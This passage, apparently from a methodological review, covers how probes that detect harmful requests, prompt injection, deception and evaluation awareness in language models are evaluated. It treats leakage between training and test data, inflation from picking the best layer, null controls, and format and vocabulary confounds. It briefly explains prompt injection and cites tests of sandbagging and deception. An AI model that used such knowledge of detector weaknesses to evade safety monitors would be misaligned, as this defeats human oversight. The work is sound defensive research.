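In a later study, they gave every evaluation wrapper the same number and grouped rows with identical requests. The 1,000 rows for each model contained 700 distinct requests. If 300 of these appeared twice and 400 once, a random split into 600 training rows and 400 test rows would leave about 36% of the test rows with a copy in training. In the new design, they split the data into five outer folds and used each in turn as the test set. Within each training portion, they used three inner folds to choose the penalty strength. They kept all copies of a request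 in one fold and used only training data for the scaling.

| Model | Old study, best layer and position | New study, plain text completion | New study, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.808 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.895 | 0.864 | 0.889 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.929 | 0.904 | 0.899 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.922 | 0.721 | 0.938 |

The rise from 0.941 to 0.983 cannot be attributed to removing the leaks, because the two studies differ in other ways. The 0.983 is for Llama in chat format, whereas the old study used plain text completion. A model responds differently in the two formats, and the labels describe those responses. The readers are also new, and they use one fixed layer at the last prompt token instead of the best of many combinations.

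Plain text completion is the closer comparison, and all four of its AUROCs are lower in the new study, by 0.025 to 0.201. One would expect a drop after removing a leak between examples with the same label, but the readers and labels differ here too, so the drop does not measure the leak either. To measure the leak, Li and colleagues would have to score the same readers on the same activations and labels under both splits, as Noël did with the word-count classifier.

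The new results still support prediction for requests that are not exact copies of training requests. They are uncertain because unsafe responses were rare. Llama gave 49 in 1,000 and Qwen3 gave 42. The 95% interval for Qwen3's AUROC was 0.807 to 0.947. The grouping also did not address near-duplicates. To check whether the readers only detect harmful requests, Li and colleagues restricted the test to those requests and found AUROCs from 0.810 to 0.973.

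### Splitting by content, template and source

An analyst should split the training and test data by whatever will be new when the detector is in use. Detection is easier on a fixed set of prompts than on new requests, new wording and new kinds of users.

| Split | What stays together | What the test score measures | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By content group | Every version of a request, and every token of a conversation | Performance on new requests in familiar wording | Cues in templates or datasets |
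| By template | Every prompt with the same wrapper | Performance under new wording | Requests that recur under other templates |
| By source dataset | Everything from one dataset | Performance on data collected in a new way | Datasets that share content or methods |

The groups have to include prompts that are related only indirectly. If one prompt paraphrases a second, and the second translates a third, all three belong in the same group. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* applies a broad version of this rule, keeping every scenario set in a company in one fold, whatever question follows it.

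Content and template splits measure different kinds of generalization, and combining them leaves some prompts unused. Suppose 700 requests each appear in seven templates, for a total of 4,900 prompts. To test on new requests in a new template, an analyst could set aside 140 requests and one template. The test set has 140 prompts, and the other 560 requests in the other six templates provide 3,360 prompts for estimation. The remaining 1,400 prompts share either a request or a template with the test set, so the analyst can't use them for estimation.

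### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much splitting the data by source changes the result, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Some prompts were harmless, and others contained jailbreaks, harmful requests or instructions hidden in material such as emails. In ordinary cross-validation, a logistic regression probe trained on examples from every dataset. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the probe trained on all but one dataset and was tested on the one left out, with each dataset left out in turn.

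| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, leaving out one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The official test sets did not reveal the problem, because they came from the same sources as the training data. On Llama, the AUROC on the official test sets of six datasets was 0.997. The size of the problem varied greatly between datasets. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. On the safeguard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

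One likely reason for the gap is that most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. This explains only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes. When Fomin also removed 16 directions that identified datasets, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points, so those directions apparently carried some useful information about attacks.

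The gap reflects more than leakage. A left-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the probe has never seen, which is a distribution shift. The AUROC also pools scores from separately fitted probes, and those scores may not share a scale. Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, which probably makes the lower scores slightly too high. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reduces the pooling problem by comparing each malicious dataset with the same set of harmless prompts.

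Even a source split can leak if two datasets are closely related. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets because they used the same system prompt. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which applies the method to 29 datasets, also merges them. Fomin kept AdvBench and HarmBench, two datasets of harmful requests, separate although their activations were similar. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

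### Which leaks matter most

The broadest comparison of leaks uses ordinary tabular data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and deliberately leaky procedures on 2,047 two-class datasets. Fitting scalers, principal components and similar steps on all the data raised the AUROC by at most 0.005. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised it by 0.040 on average over picking one at random. Some of that gain is real, because some configurations are better, but Roth attributes about 90% of it to noise at the typical dataset size.

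Copies of test rows in the training data inflated scores more when the model could memorise them. With 30% duplication, the inflation was 0.064 larger for decision trees than for logistic regression. Splitting related rows between the training and test sets added only 0.01, but Roth could test this on just one dataset because most public datasets no longer contain the columns that identify a person or item.

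Roth leaves open whether these results extend to text and grouped data. Roth's typical dataset had 1,901 rows and 18 columns, whereas a contrast set may have a few hundred rows and thousands of coordinates. With so many coordinates, logistic regression can memorise its training examples, so duplicates may affect it more than they did in Roth's datasets. Roth also found that choosing features on all the data added 0.001 when there were few columns, but 0.018 on average when there was more than one column for every ten rows.

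Related rows are probably a much larger danger for concept directions than for Roth's tables, because analysts deliberately create such rows as pairs, templates and tokens. Kirin's 23-point correction is far larger than the average effects Roth measured at typical dataset sizes, even allowing for the other changes. Grouping is therefore the first thing to check, followed by choices that used test scores, such as which layer to use. Scaling probably matters least, but Roth's limit of 0.005 can't be relied on when coordinates far outnumber examples, and fitting the scaler on the estimation set takes almost no extra work.

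## Choosing the best layer, and the score a meaningless direction would get

Choosing a layer by its test score can inflate the reported score, even if no test example was used to compute the directions. Suppose an analyst computes a direction at each of a model's 40 layers from the estimation set, scores all 40 on the test set and reports the highest score. That choice favours layers that happened to do well on those particular test examples.

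### What the best of many layers gains by chance

Take a test set of 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and a direction whose scores have nothing to do with the classes. Its AUROC averages 0.5 and has a standard error of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)) = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

The highest of 20 independent normal values averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 independent layers has an average AUROC of 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.058, or about 0.61. If the analyst also reverses any direction with an AUROC below 0.5, so that 0.35 becomes 0.65, the average for the best layer rises to 0.63.

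| Independent layers | 50 per class, sign fixed | 50 per class, better sign | 200 per class, sign fixed | 200 per class, better sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Trying several token positions at every layer adds candidates. Quadrupling the test set halves the inflation, while cutting the candidates from 100 to 20 removes only about a quarter of it.

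A real model's layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. Neighbouring layers therefore make similar errors, and 40 layers may behave like far fewer independent ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) scored directions on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. For each of 15 models, they reported the layer whose AUROC was farthest from 0.5 on those items. Noël estimates that these models have the equivalent of 4.0 to 44.5 independent layers. With 200 items per class, choosing among that many layers would raise a meaningless direction's AUROC to between 0.54 and 0.57 on average.

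Averaging over layers can hide how well a meaningless direction scores at its best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled training labels, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to chance, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. It is fairer to compare a best-layer score from real labels with 0.622 than with 0.488. Real labels still did better, at 0.710 to 0.770.

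When the directions do detect something, picking the best layer inflates the score more if the layers perform similarly. If one layer is clearly better than the rest, the analyst would pick it on almost any test set, so its score is barely inflated. But if 20 independent layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, the highest test score among them would average roughly 0.88 with 50 examples per class.

### Choosing the layer on other data

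If the analyst chooses the layer on the selection set instead, the best of 20 meaningless directions averages 0.61 there but 0.50 on the test set.

Cross-validation on the estimation data can replace a separate selection set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare 32 layers, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which predicts whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass, similarly grouped its folds by problem. However, the second paper reports the best layer's cross-validated score without testing that layer on further held-out data, so the score still includes the gain from selection.

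Nested cross-validation makes the choice and measures the result without a fixed selection set. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would solve a programming task:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the 444 tasks as the outer test set.
2. Within the other 80%, run five-fold cross-validation on all 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalty strengths.
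3. Refit the best combination on the whole 80% and score it once on the outer test set.
4. Repeat with 50 random splits and average the scores.

The average AUROC was 0.881. The inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, so this average applies to the whole procedure of choosing and fitting, not to any single layer. The choice of layer made little difference, because the eight layers' cross-validated scores ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 describes variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard approximation gives about ±0.035 for a new set of tasks.

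A third option is to fix the layer before seeing any scores, for example at the middle of the model or wherever an earlier study found the best result. This uses up no data, but it may miss a better layer. It also fails if the earlier study chose its layer on the same public test set. This is a risk for evaluation awareness because Chaudhary and colleagues, Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) all picked their best layers on items from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

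None of these remedies guarantees a good layer for data unlike the selection data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for two lie probes. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, which were chosen with role-play data. For one probe, moving from layer 4 to layer 22 raised the score on one test from 0.645 to 0.862 but lowered it on another from 0.520 to 0.170. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* applied a conflict probe to claims in which a model had either copied an altered year from a biography or given the original year instead. Two selection rules based on the training data selected layer 20, where the AUROC was 0.63. The AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28, but an analyst could learn that only by looking at the test scores.

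### Null tests that repeat the selection

Even after a study has reported its best layer, the analyst can still estimate the score the same procedure would have produced without any information about the concept. In a null test, the analyst removes that information, reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and sign, and records the best score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of null scores. The floor is their average or, for a stricter comparison, their 95th percentile. The explanations the test can rule out depend on which part of the data or procedure the analyst randomises.

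| What the analyst randomises | What a score well above the floor rules out |
|---|---|
| All labels, including those of the test set | Chance and the choice of layer |
| Only the labels that define the direction | Also differences between the test classes that a meaningless direction would pick up |
| The direction itself | The same, for arbitrary directions |
| The network's weights | Information that was already in the words and survives untrained layers |

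*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula for turning B null runs into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real run among the possible outcomes, so p can never be less than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 runs. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures because it did not correct for the number of regions tested, and scanning layers without correcting for the number of layers is the same mistake.

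In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested a truth direction on 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each of 200 null runs, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and scanned all 29 layers again. The best layer's score averaged 0.588 across the null runs, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. The real direction scored 0.938, which no null run matched, so p was about 0.005 (1/201).

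A meaningless direction can score higher still. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used probes to distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones in the activations of four Polish models, keeping whichever sign of each probe scored better. With shuffled labels, the best layer averaged about 0.65, and the 95th percentile was 0.721 to 0.742 depending on the model. The real probes scored 0.990 to 1.000, so choosing the best layer and sign cannot explain their results. They still scored 0.977 to 0.993 when Brzezinka chose the layer on half the names and tested it on the other half. The best layer scored only 0.584 on a harder problem, predicting whether the smallest model would answer correctly about a famous athlete. A single run with shuffled labels scored 0.677 there. Someone who compared 0.584 with 0.5 might have reported a weak signal.

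Taking the best layer's score in each null run gives a single p-value for the whole scan. Testing each layer separately means correcting for the number of tests, which can require many more runs. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* compared each of 21 layers with 100 shuffled-label probes. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.01, which the correction raises to about 0.21, so no layer could have reached significance.

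### Control tasks and randomised networks

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random part of speech, the same at every occurrence, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

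Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 points) than on the second (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this design. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes the task a poor match for the real one.

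The control for a concept direction should contain whatever shortcut the analyst suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Activations early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real probes, which may slightly favour the real ones.

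Randomising the network's weights tests whether the model's training contributed to a probe's accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT, a small language model, and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers were distinguishable. Layers with random weights still preserve a good deal of information about which words the text contains, and that is often enough for a probe to succeed. A detector that fails this test may still work, but a classifier that reads the text directly might do as well.

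### Why a random direction can separate the classes

If *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* had shuffled both the training and test labels, it would have found a floor near chance for any one layer. With its 108 overridden and 62 copied years, 95% of AUROCs would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 from sampling noise alone. But on the true labels, 95% of random directions at the last layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91, and many of them separated the classes strongly.

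Noël explains how this happens. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two test classes. A random direction in d dimensions captures on average 1/d of the squared length of δ. It also captures 1/d of the total variance, so d cancels:

expected squared separation ≈ ‖δ‖² / total variance

If the noise were equal in 4,096 dimensions and the classes were two standard deviations apart, a random direction would typically have an AUROC of 0.51. With ten dimensions, it would be 0.67. Real activations are closer to the ten-dimensional case when most of their variance lies in a few directions and the classes differ along those directions. In Noël's data, where test items are multiple-choice questions and deployment items are ordinary requests, the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer when the direction's sign is chosen to give the higher score. The measured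 average was 0.599. Noël considers the formula accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the ratio varied eightfold between models while the measured AUROC hardly changed.

Adding test examples doesn't lower this part of the floor, because the classes really differ, even if only in confounds such as format or length.

The average AUROC of random directions is a poor control. For every direction that scores 0.8 there is an opposite one that scores 0.2, so the average is always near 0.5, and the spread is more informative. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports a best-layer AUROC of 0.814 on 120 items. Ten random directions at that layer averaged 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102, about twice what sampling noise would produce if the classes were equal in size. The real direction's score is more than three standard deviations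 above the random average, but it is the best score from all the layers, and the random scores were not selected this way.

The spread of scores for random directions varies between datasets. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of all six models, with narrow bands around the average. They read only the last token, whereas Noël averaged over the whole prompt, which may reflect format and vocabulary more strongly.

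*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Its probes for recognising deceptive text had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. These scores exceeded the 95th percentile of both controls, which was 0.53 to 0.54 for shuffled labels and 0.75 to 0.87 for random directions. The same directions scored only 0.66 to 0.69 while the model was generating deceptive answers. That is below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.73 in one model and 0.82 in the other, although it would look like a signal if compared only with shuffled labels.

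The simplest way to draw random directions is to make every direction equally likely, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) compares its deception directions with 1,000 drawn this way. But the error in a difference of means is largest where the activations vary most, so random directions with the same covariance as the estimation data more closely resemble a badly estimated direction. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, only the last of 21 layers beat random directions after correction, under either choice. No layer beat them when they were drawn with the covariance of the test claims.

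### How far published scores exceed the floor

Noël applied these ideas to the directions that Manek had released for evaluation awareness. Manek computed each direction from 204 questions, subtracting the activation for one answer letter from the activation for the other and averaging the differences. The control reverses the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random

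Everything else stays the same, including the true labels of the test items and the choice of the layer whose score is farthest from 0.5. Manek's released code contains two ways of formatting the prompts but no record of which one produced the published numbers, so Noël ran 200 controls for each of four Qwen2.5 models in both formats.

On average, the control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published score, measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published AUROC was 0.69, and the controls averaged 0.72 in one format and 0.70 in the other. For the smallest model, the published AUROC of 0.711 was 2.07 standard deviations above the control average in one format but 0.18 in the other. No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the control average in both formats.

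Noël then ran similar comparisons with new directions for evaluation awareness and for refusal. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by two standard deviations. But the median excess was 1.8 standard deviations, so at least six of the 11 were that far above their floor and might pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. For refusal, the real directions had AUROCs near 1, so they could not beat a high-scoring control by much. Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with a refusal direction, so a direction that fails to clear its floor is not necessarily meaningless.

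The control is weaker when pairs are closely matched. If every pair differed by the same vector, flipping some of the signs would only shrink or reverse that vector, so a score that ignores sign would be the same for the control as for the real direction. Manek's pairs mostly avoid this problem because the difference from a single pair is only weakly aligned with the full direction. Principal components are fully affected because, as Vicidomini proves, swapping labels within pairs leaves the axis unchanged. The floor of 0.664 for the truth direction therefore accounts for chance and layer selection but not surface differences.

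### How stable the best layer is

Some studies also draw conclusions from where the best layer is. Manek found that the best layer for evaluation awareness moved from late in small models to early in large ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 96% to 97% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B models, but 2% to 3% of the way through the 14B and 32B models.

The best layer is hard to identify when many layers score almost equally. Noël resampled the test items and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the worst case. Some models had one best layer across all resamples, and others had as many as 11. Noël concludes that the best layer's depth may shift with model size, but that these data cannot establish it. Manek's largest shifts are well above the median range, so some of the pattern may be real. Reporting how often each layer scores best, as Di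 Cicco does, would show readers how reliable the best layer's position is.

Chaudhary and colleagues' main result holds up better. They found that evaluation-awareness scores rise with model size across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which could produce such a trend by itself. Noël estimated how much layer selection raised each model's score. The gain made up a median of 30% of the reported score, but it hardly grew with model size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

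This correction covers only the choice of layer. Noël did not run the shuffled-label control on these models, which would have required the original contrast prompts and new activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis after its smaller models scored unusually high, and cited reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data. Subtracting a floor cannot correct for that exclusion, or for the wording of the contrast prompts, which could reverse the trend in Noël's experiments.

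## Format and vocabulary as false signals in request and test detectors

A direction can pass every test for whether its result is due to chance and still respond to the wrong property. This has happened with detectors of harmful requests and evaluation awareness, where the datasets usually contrasted differ in format and vocabulary as well as in the concept.

### Why a clean split misses a shared confound

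As with answer length in the invented example, a random split puts the same confound in both the training and test data, so a probe that relies on it does well on both.

Suppose one coordinate of the activations reflects the concept and another the confound, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. The classes are 1 apart on the concept and 3 apart on the confound. With unlimited data, the difference of means is (1, 3), and its performance depends on how the confound relates to the concept in the test data.

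| Confound in the test data | Separation along (1, 3) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the estimation data | 3.16 | 0.99 |
| No difference between the classes | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Reversed | −2.53 | 0.04 |

The concept coordinate alone would score 0.76 in every row, so when a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the concept.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) measured a confound of this kind in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read, such as an email. The standard evaluation compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text, and did not use the model's activations.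 On new tasks in familiar applications, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. When they compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

### Harmful-request probes on unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines trained on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. Their accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

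They then trained detectors on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful, and Dolly, which is harmless. A perfect detector would flag every prompt in HarmBench and AdvBench and none in Dolly. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Test dataset | Flagged after training on BeaverTailsEval | Flagged after training on ForbiddenQuestions |
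|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 12.4–20.8% | 4.8–11.0% |

The paper summarises the loss of accuracy as 15 to 99 points, which covers most of the results. The loss was 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets but only 4 to 21 on Dolly. These figures depend on the threshold because each test dataset contains a single class. But a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the loss, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

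One likely reason is that BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had partly learned to separate questions from instructions would fail to flag most of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases, on the same pairs of datasets. Accuracy within a dataset pair was 84% to 100%, and most results were above 95%.
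- **Harmless rewrites.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each request with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- **Alarming words.** On safe prompts from XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

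The rewrites are the strongest evidence because they keep the sentence structure and remove the harm. The word-count result shows that vocabulary is enough to separate these datasets, but two classifiers can both score near 100% using different cues. The recovery after rewording is also hard to interpret because these probes tend to label unfamiliar text harmless, as they did with HarmBench, and that is the correct label here. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would show whether the probes still detect them.

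### Is harmfulness missing from the activations?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness, and this is well supported for these probes. They also argue that the weakness is inherent in probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network did just as badly on the rewrites. That does not follow, because all the classifiers had the same training data, in which sentence patterns and vocabulary predicted the label. In the two-coordinate example, any reasonable classifier would give the confound a large weight.

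When asked directly, three models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful and nearly all of those in Alpaca and Dolly as harmless, so they probably have a concept of harm. But a model might judge harmfulness only when asked, in which case the judgement would not be in the activations the probes read. Vocabulary alone might also be enough to separate these four datasets, and the test did not include the harmless rewrites.

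A better training set gives more direct evidence. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 XSTest prompts. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, kept each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. In four models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728. The models' activations therefore contain information about harmfulness that the text classifier could not extract from a few hundred examples. A text classifier with more training might close part of the gap.

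The probes did less well on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At the default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Matching the vocabulary evidently helped the probes track harmfulness more closely, but their scores still depended partly on how harmful a prompt sounds.

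Training on more sources can also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on 13 benchmarks. It also added a short instruction after the user's request to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This change raised the average AUROC over nine datasets with attacks by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so most of the improvement in ranking came from asking for a classification. However, naming the real classes helped the Llama and Gemma probes catch more attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

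The Gemma result suggests why the instruction helps. The difference-of-means directions from different attack sources had an average cosine of only 0.18 without the instruction and 0.90 with it. The instruction also raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93 when a direction from the other sources was used to separate attacks in the left-out source from harmless prompts. For Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. These attack datasets evidently share a direction, but it need not represent harmfulness. The harmless prompts came mostly from other datasets, so the direction could reflect a style common to attacks. *Prompted to Discriminate* does not claim that its probes detect harmfulness itself.

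Together, these results suggest that the training data in *False Sense of Security* did not isolate harmfulness, but they do not show how cleanly a linear probe could isolate it with ideal data.

### High scores before the model has learned anything

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi tracked harmfulness directions across 39 of the training checkpoints that developers released for Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they computed a separate direction for each of seven kinds of harm, using the difference of means between harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

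The AUROC on held-out prompts was already about 0.9 or higher at the first checkpoint, when the weights were at or near their random starting values. The researchers had expected it to rise as the model learned. As with the copies of BERT with random weights, the activations could still reflect which words the prompt contained even then. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary and the same meaning, the AUROC at early checkpoints dropped to roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

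Pace and colleagues also tested their directions on the rewrites from *False Sense of Security*. The AUROC for separating harmful requests from harmless versions with the same structure was about 0.5 to 0.7 at the first checkpoint and tended to rise during training. This adds to the earlier result, which counted how many rewrites crossed a threshold, because a probe can flag most of the harmless rewrites and still score the harmful originals higher.

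When they used the reworded harmless versions instead, high AUROCs reappeared early in training. Rewriting only one class to remove a confound can easily add another, and here it created a new difference in style because the harmful requests had kept their original wording.

The AUROC of a direction for true and false statements about cities started much lower and rose gradually, so the method does not automatically produce high early scores. However, the two datasets differ too much to show whether the concept or the data caused the difference.

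### What the probes for evaluation awareness measured

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, concluded that Llama-3.3-70B internally represents the difference between tests and real use, and that it may already represent current safety tests as artificial.

They built six contrast sets and computed a difference of means for each at all 80 layers, giving 480 directions. For each contrast set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on the Situational Awareness Dataset items that Chaudhary and colleagues also used. The six selected directions scored between 0.642 and 0.829. For their main experiments, they chose a direction from simple questions answered yes or no, such as whether the model was aware of being in an evaluation. This direction scored 0.816 and generalised best to other datasets. They set its threshold on the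 same Situational Awareness Dataset items.

The 0.816 is therefore a selection score, not a test score. Meaningless directions can also score well on these items. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Noël's control directions averaged 0.70 to 0.72 at their best layer. Nguyen and colleagues compared their direction with prompt length (0.584), the number of special characters (0.598), and random directions at the same layer (0.517). They took the gap as evidence that their direction did not depend on spurious correlations, but the layer was not chosen to maximize the random directions' score, so 0.517 is too low a baseline.

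None of those baselines uses the words themselves. Noël's word-count classifier, trained on the same set, scored 0.993, while length alone scored 0.595, close to the figure Nguyen and colleagues found. Words such as "choice", "choices" and "would" marked the test items, which are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and words such as "write", "message" and "me" marked the real requests. Noël notes that comparing the classifier with a direction is unfair, because the classifier was trained on this set's labels and the direction was not. Still, any direction that responds to multiple-choice format could score well on this set without representing evaluation awareness.

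Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this in their own probe. Prompts that it classified as tests often had more structure, and it misclassified some users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. When they applied the probe to four sets of deception tests, it classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of those on deliberate underperformance and 81% of those on role-playing, but only 37% of a set with short, realistic situations. These percentages could mean that the model recognised the first three sets as tests or that the probe responded to their format.

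### Separating format from context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context from format by combining each context with each format. The standard contrast uses only two of the four resulting groups, benchmark questions and casual user requests.

| | From a test dataset | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
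| Casual format | First turns of MuTual dialogues | First turns of ShareGPT conversations |

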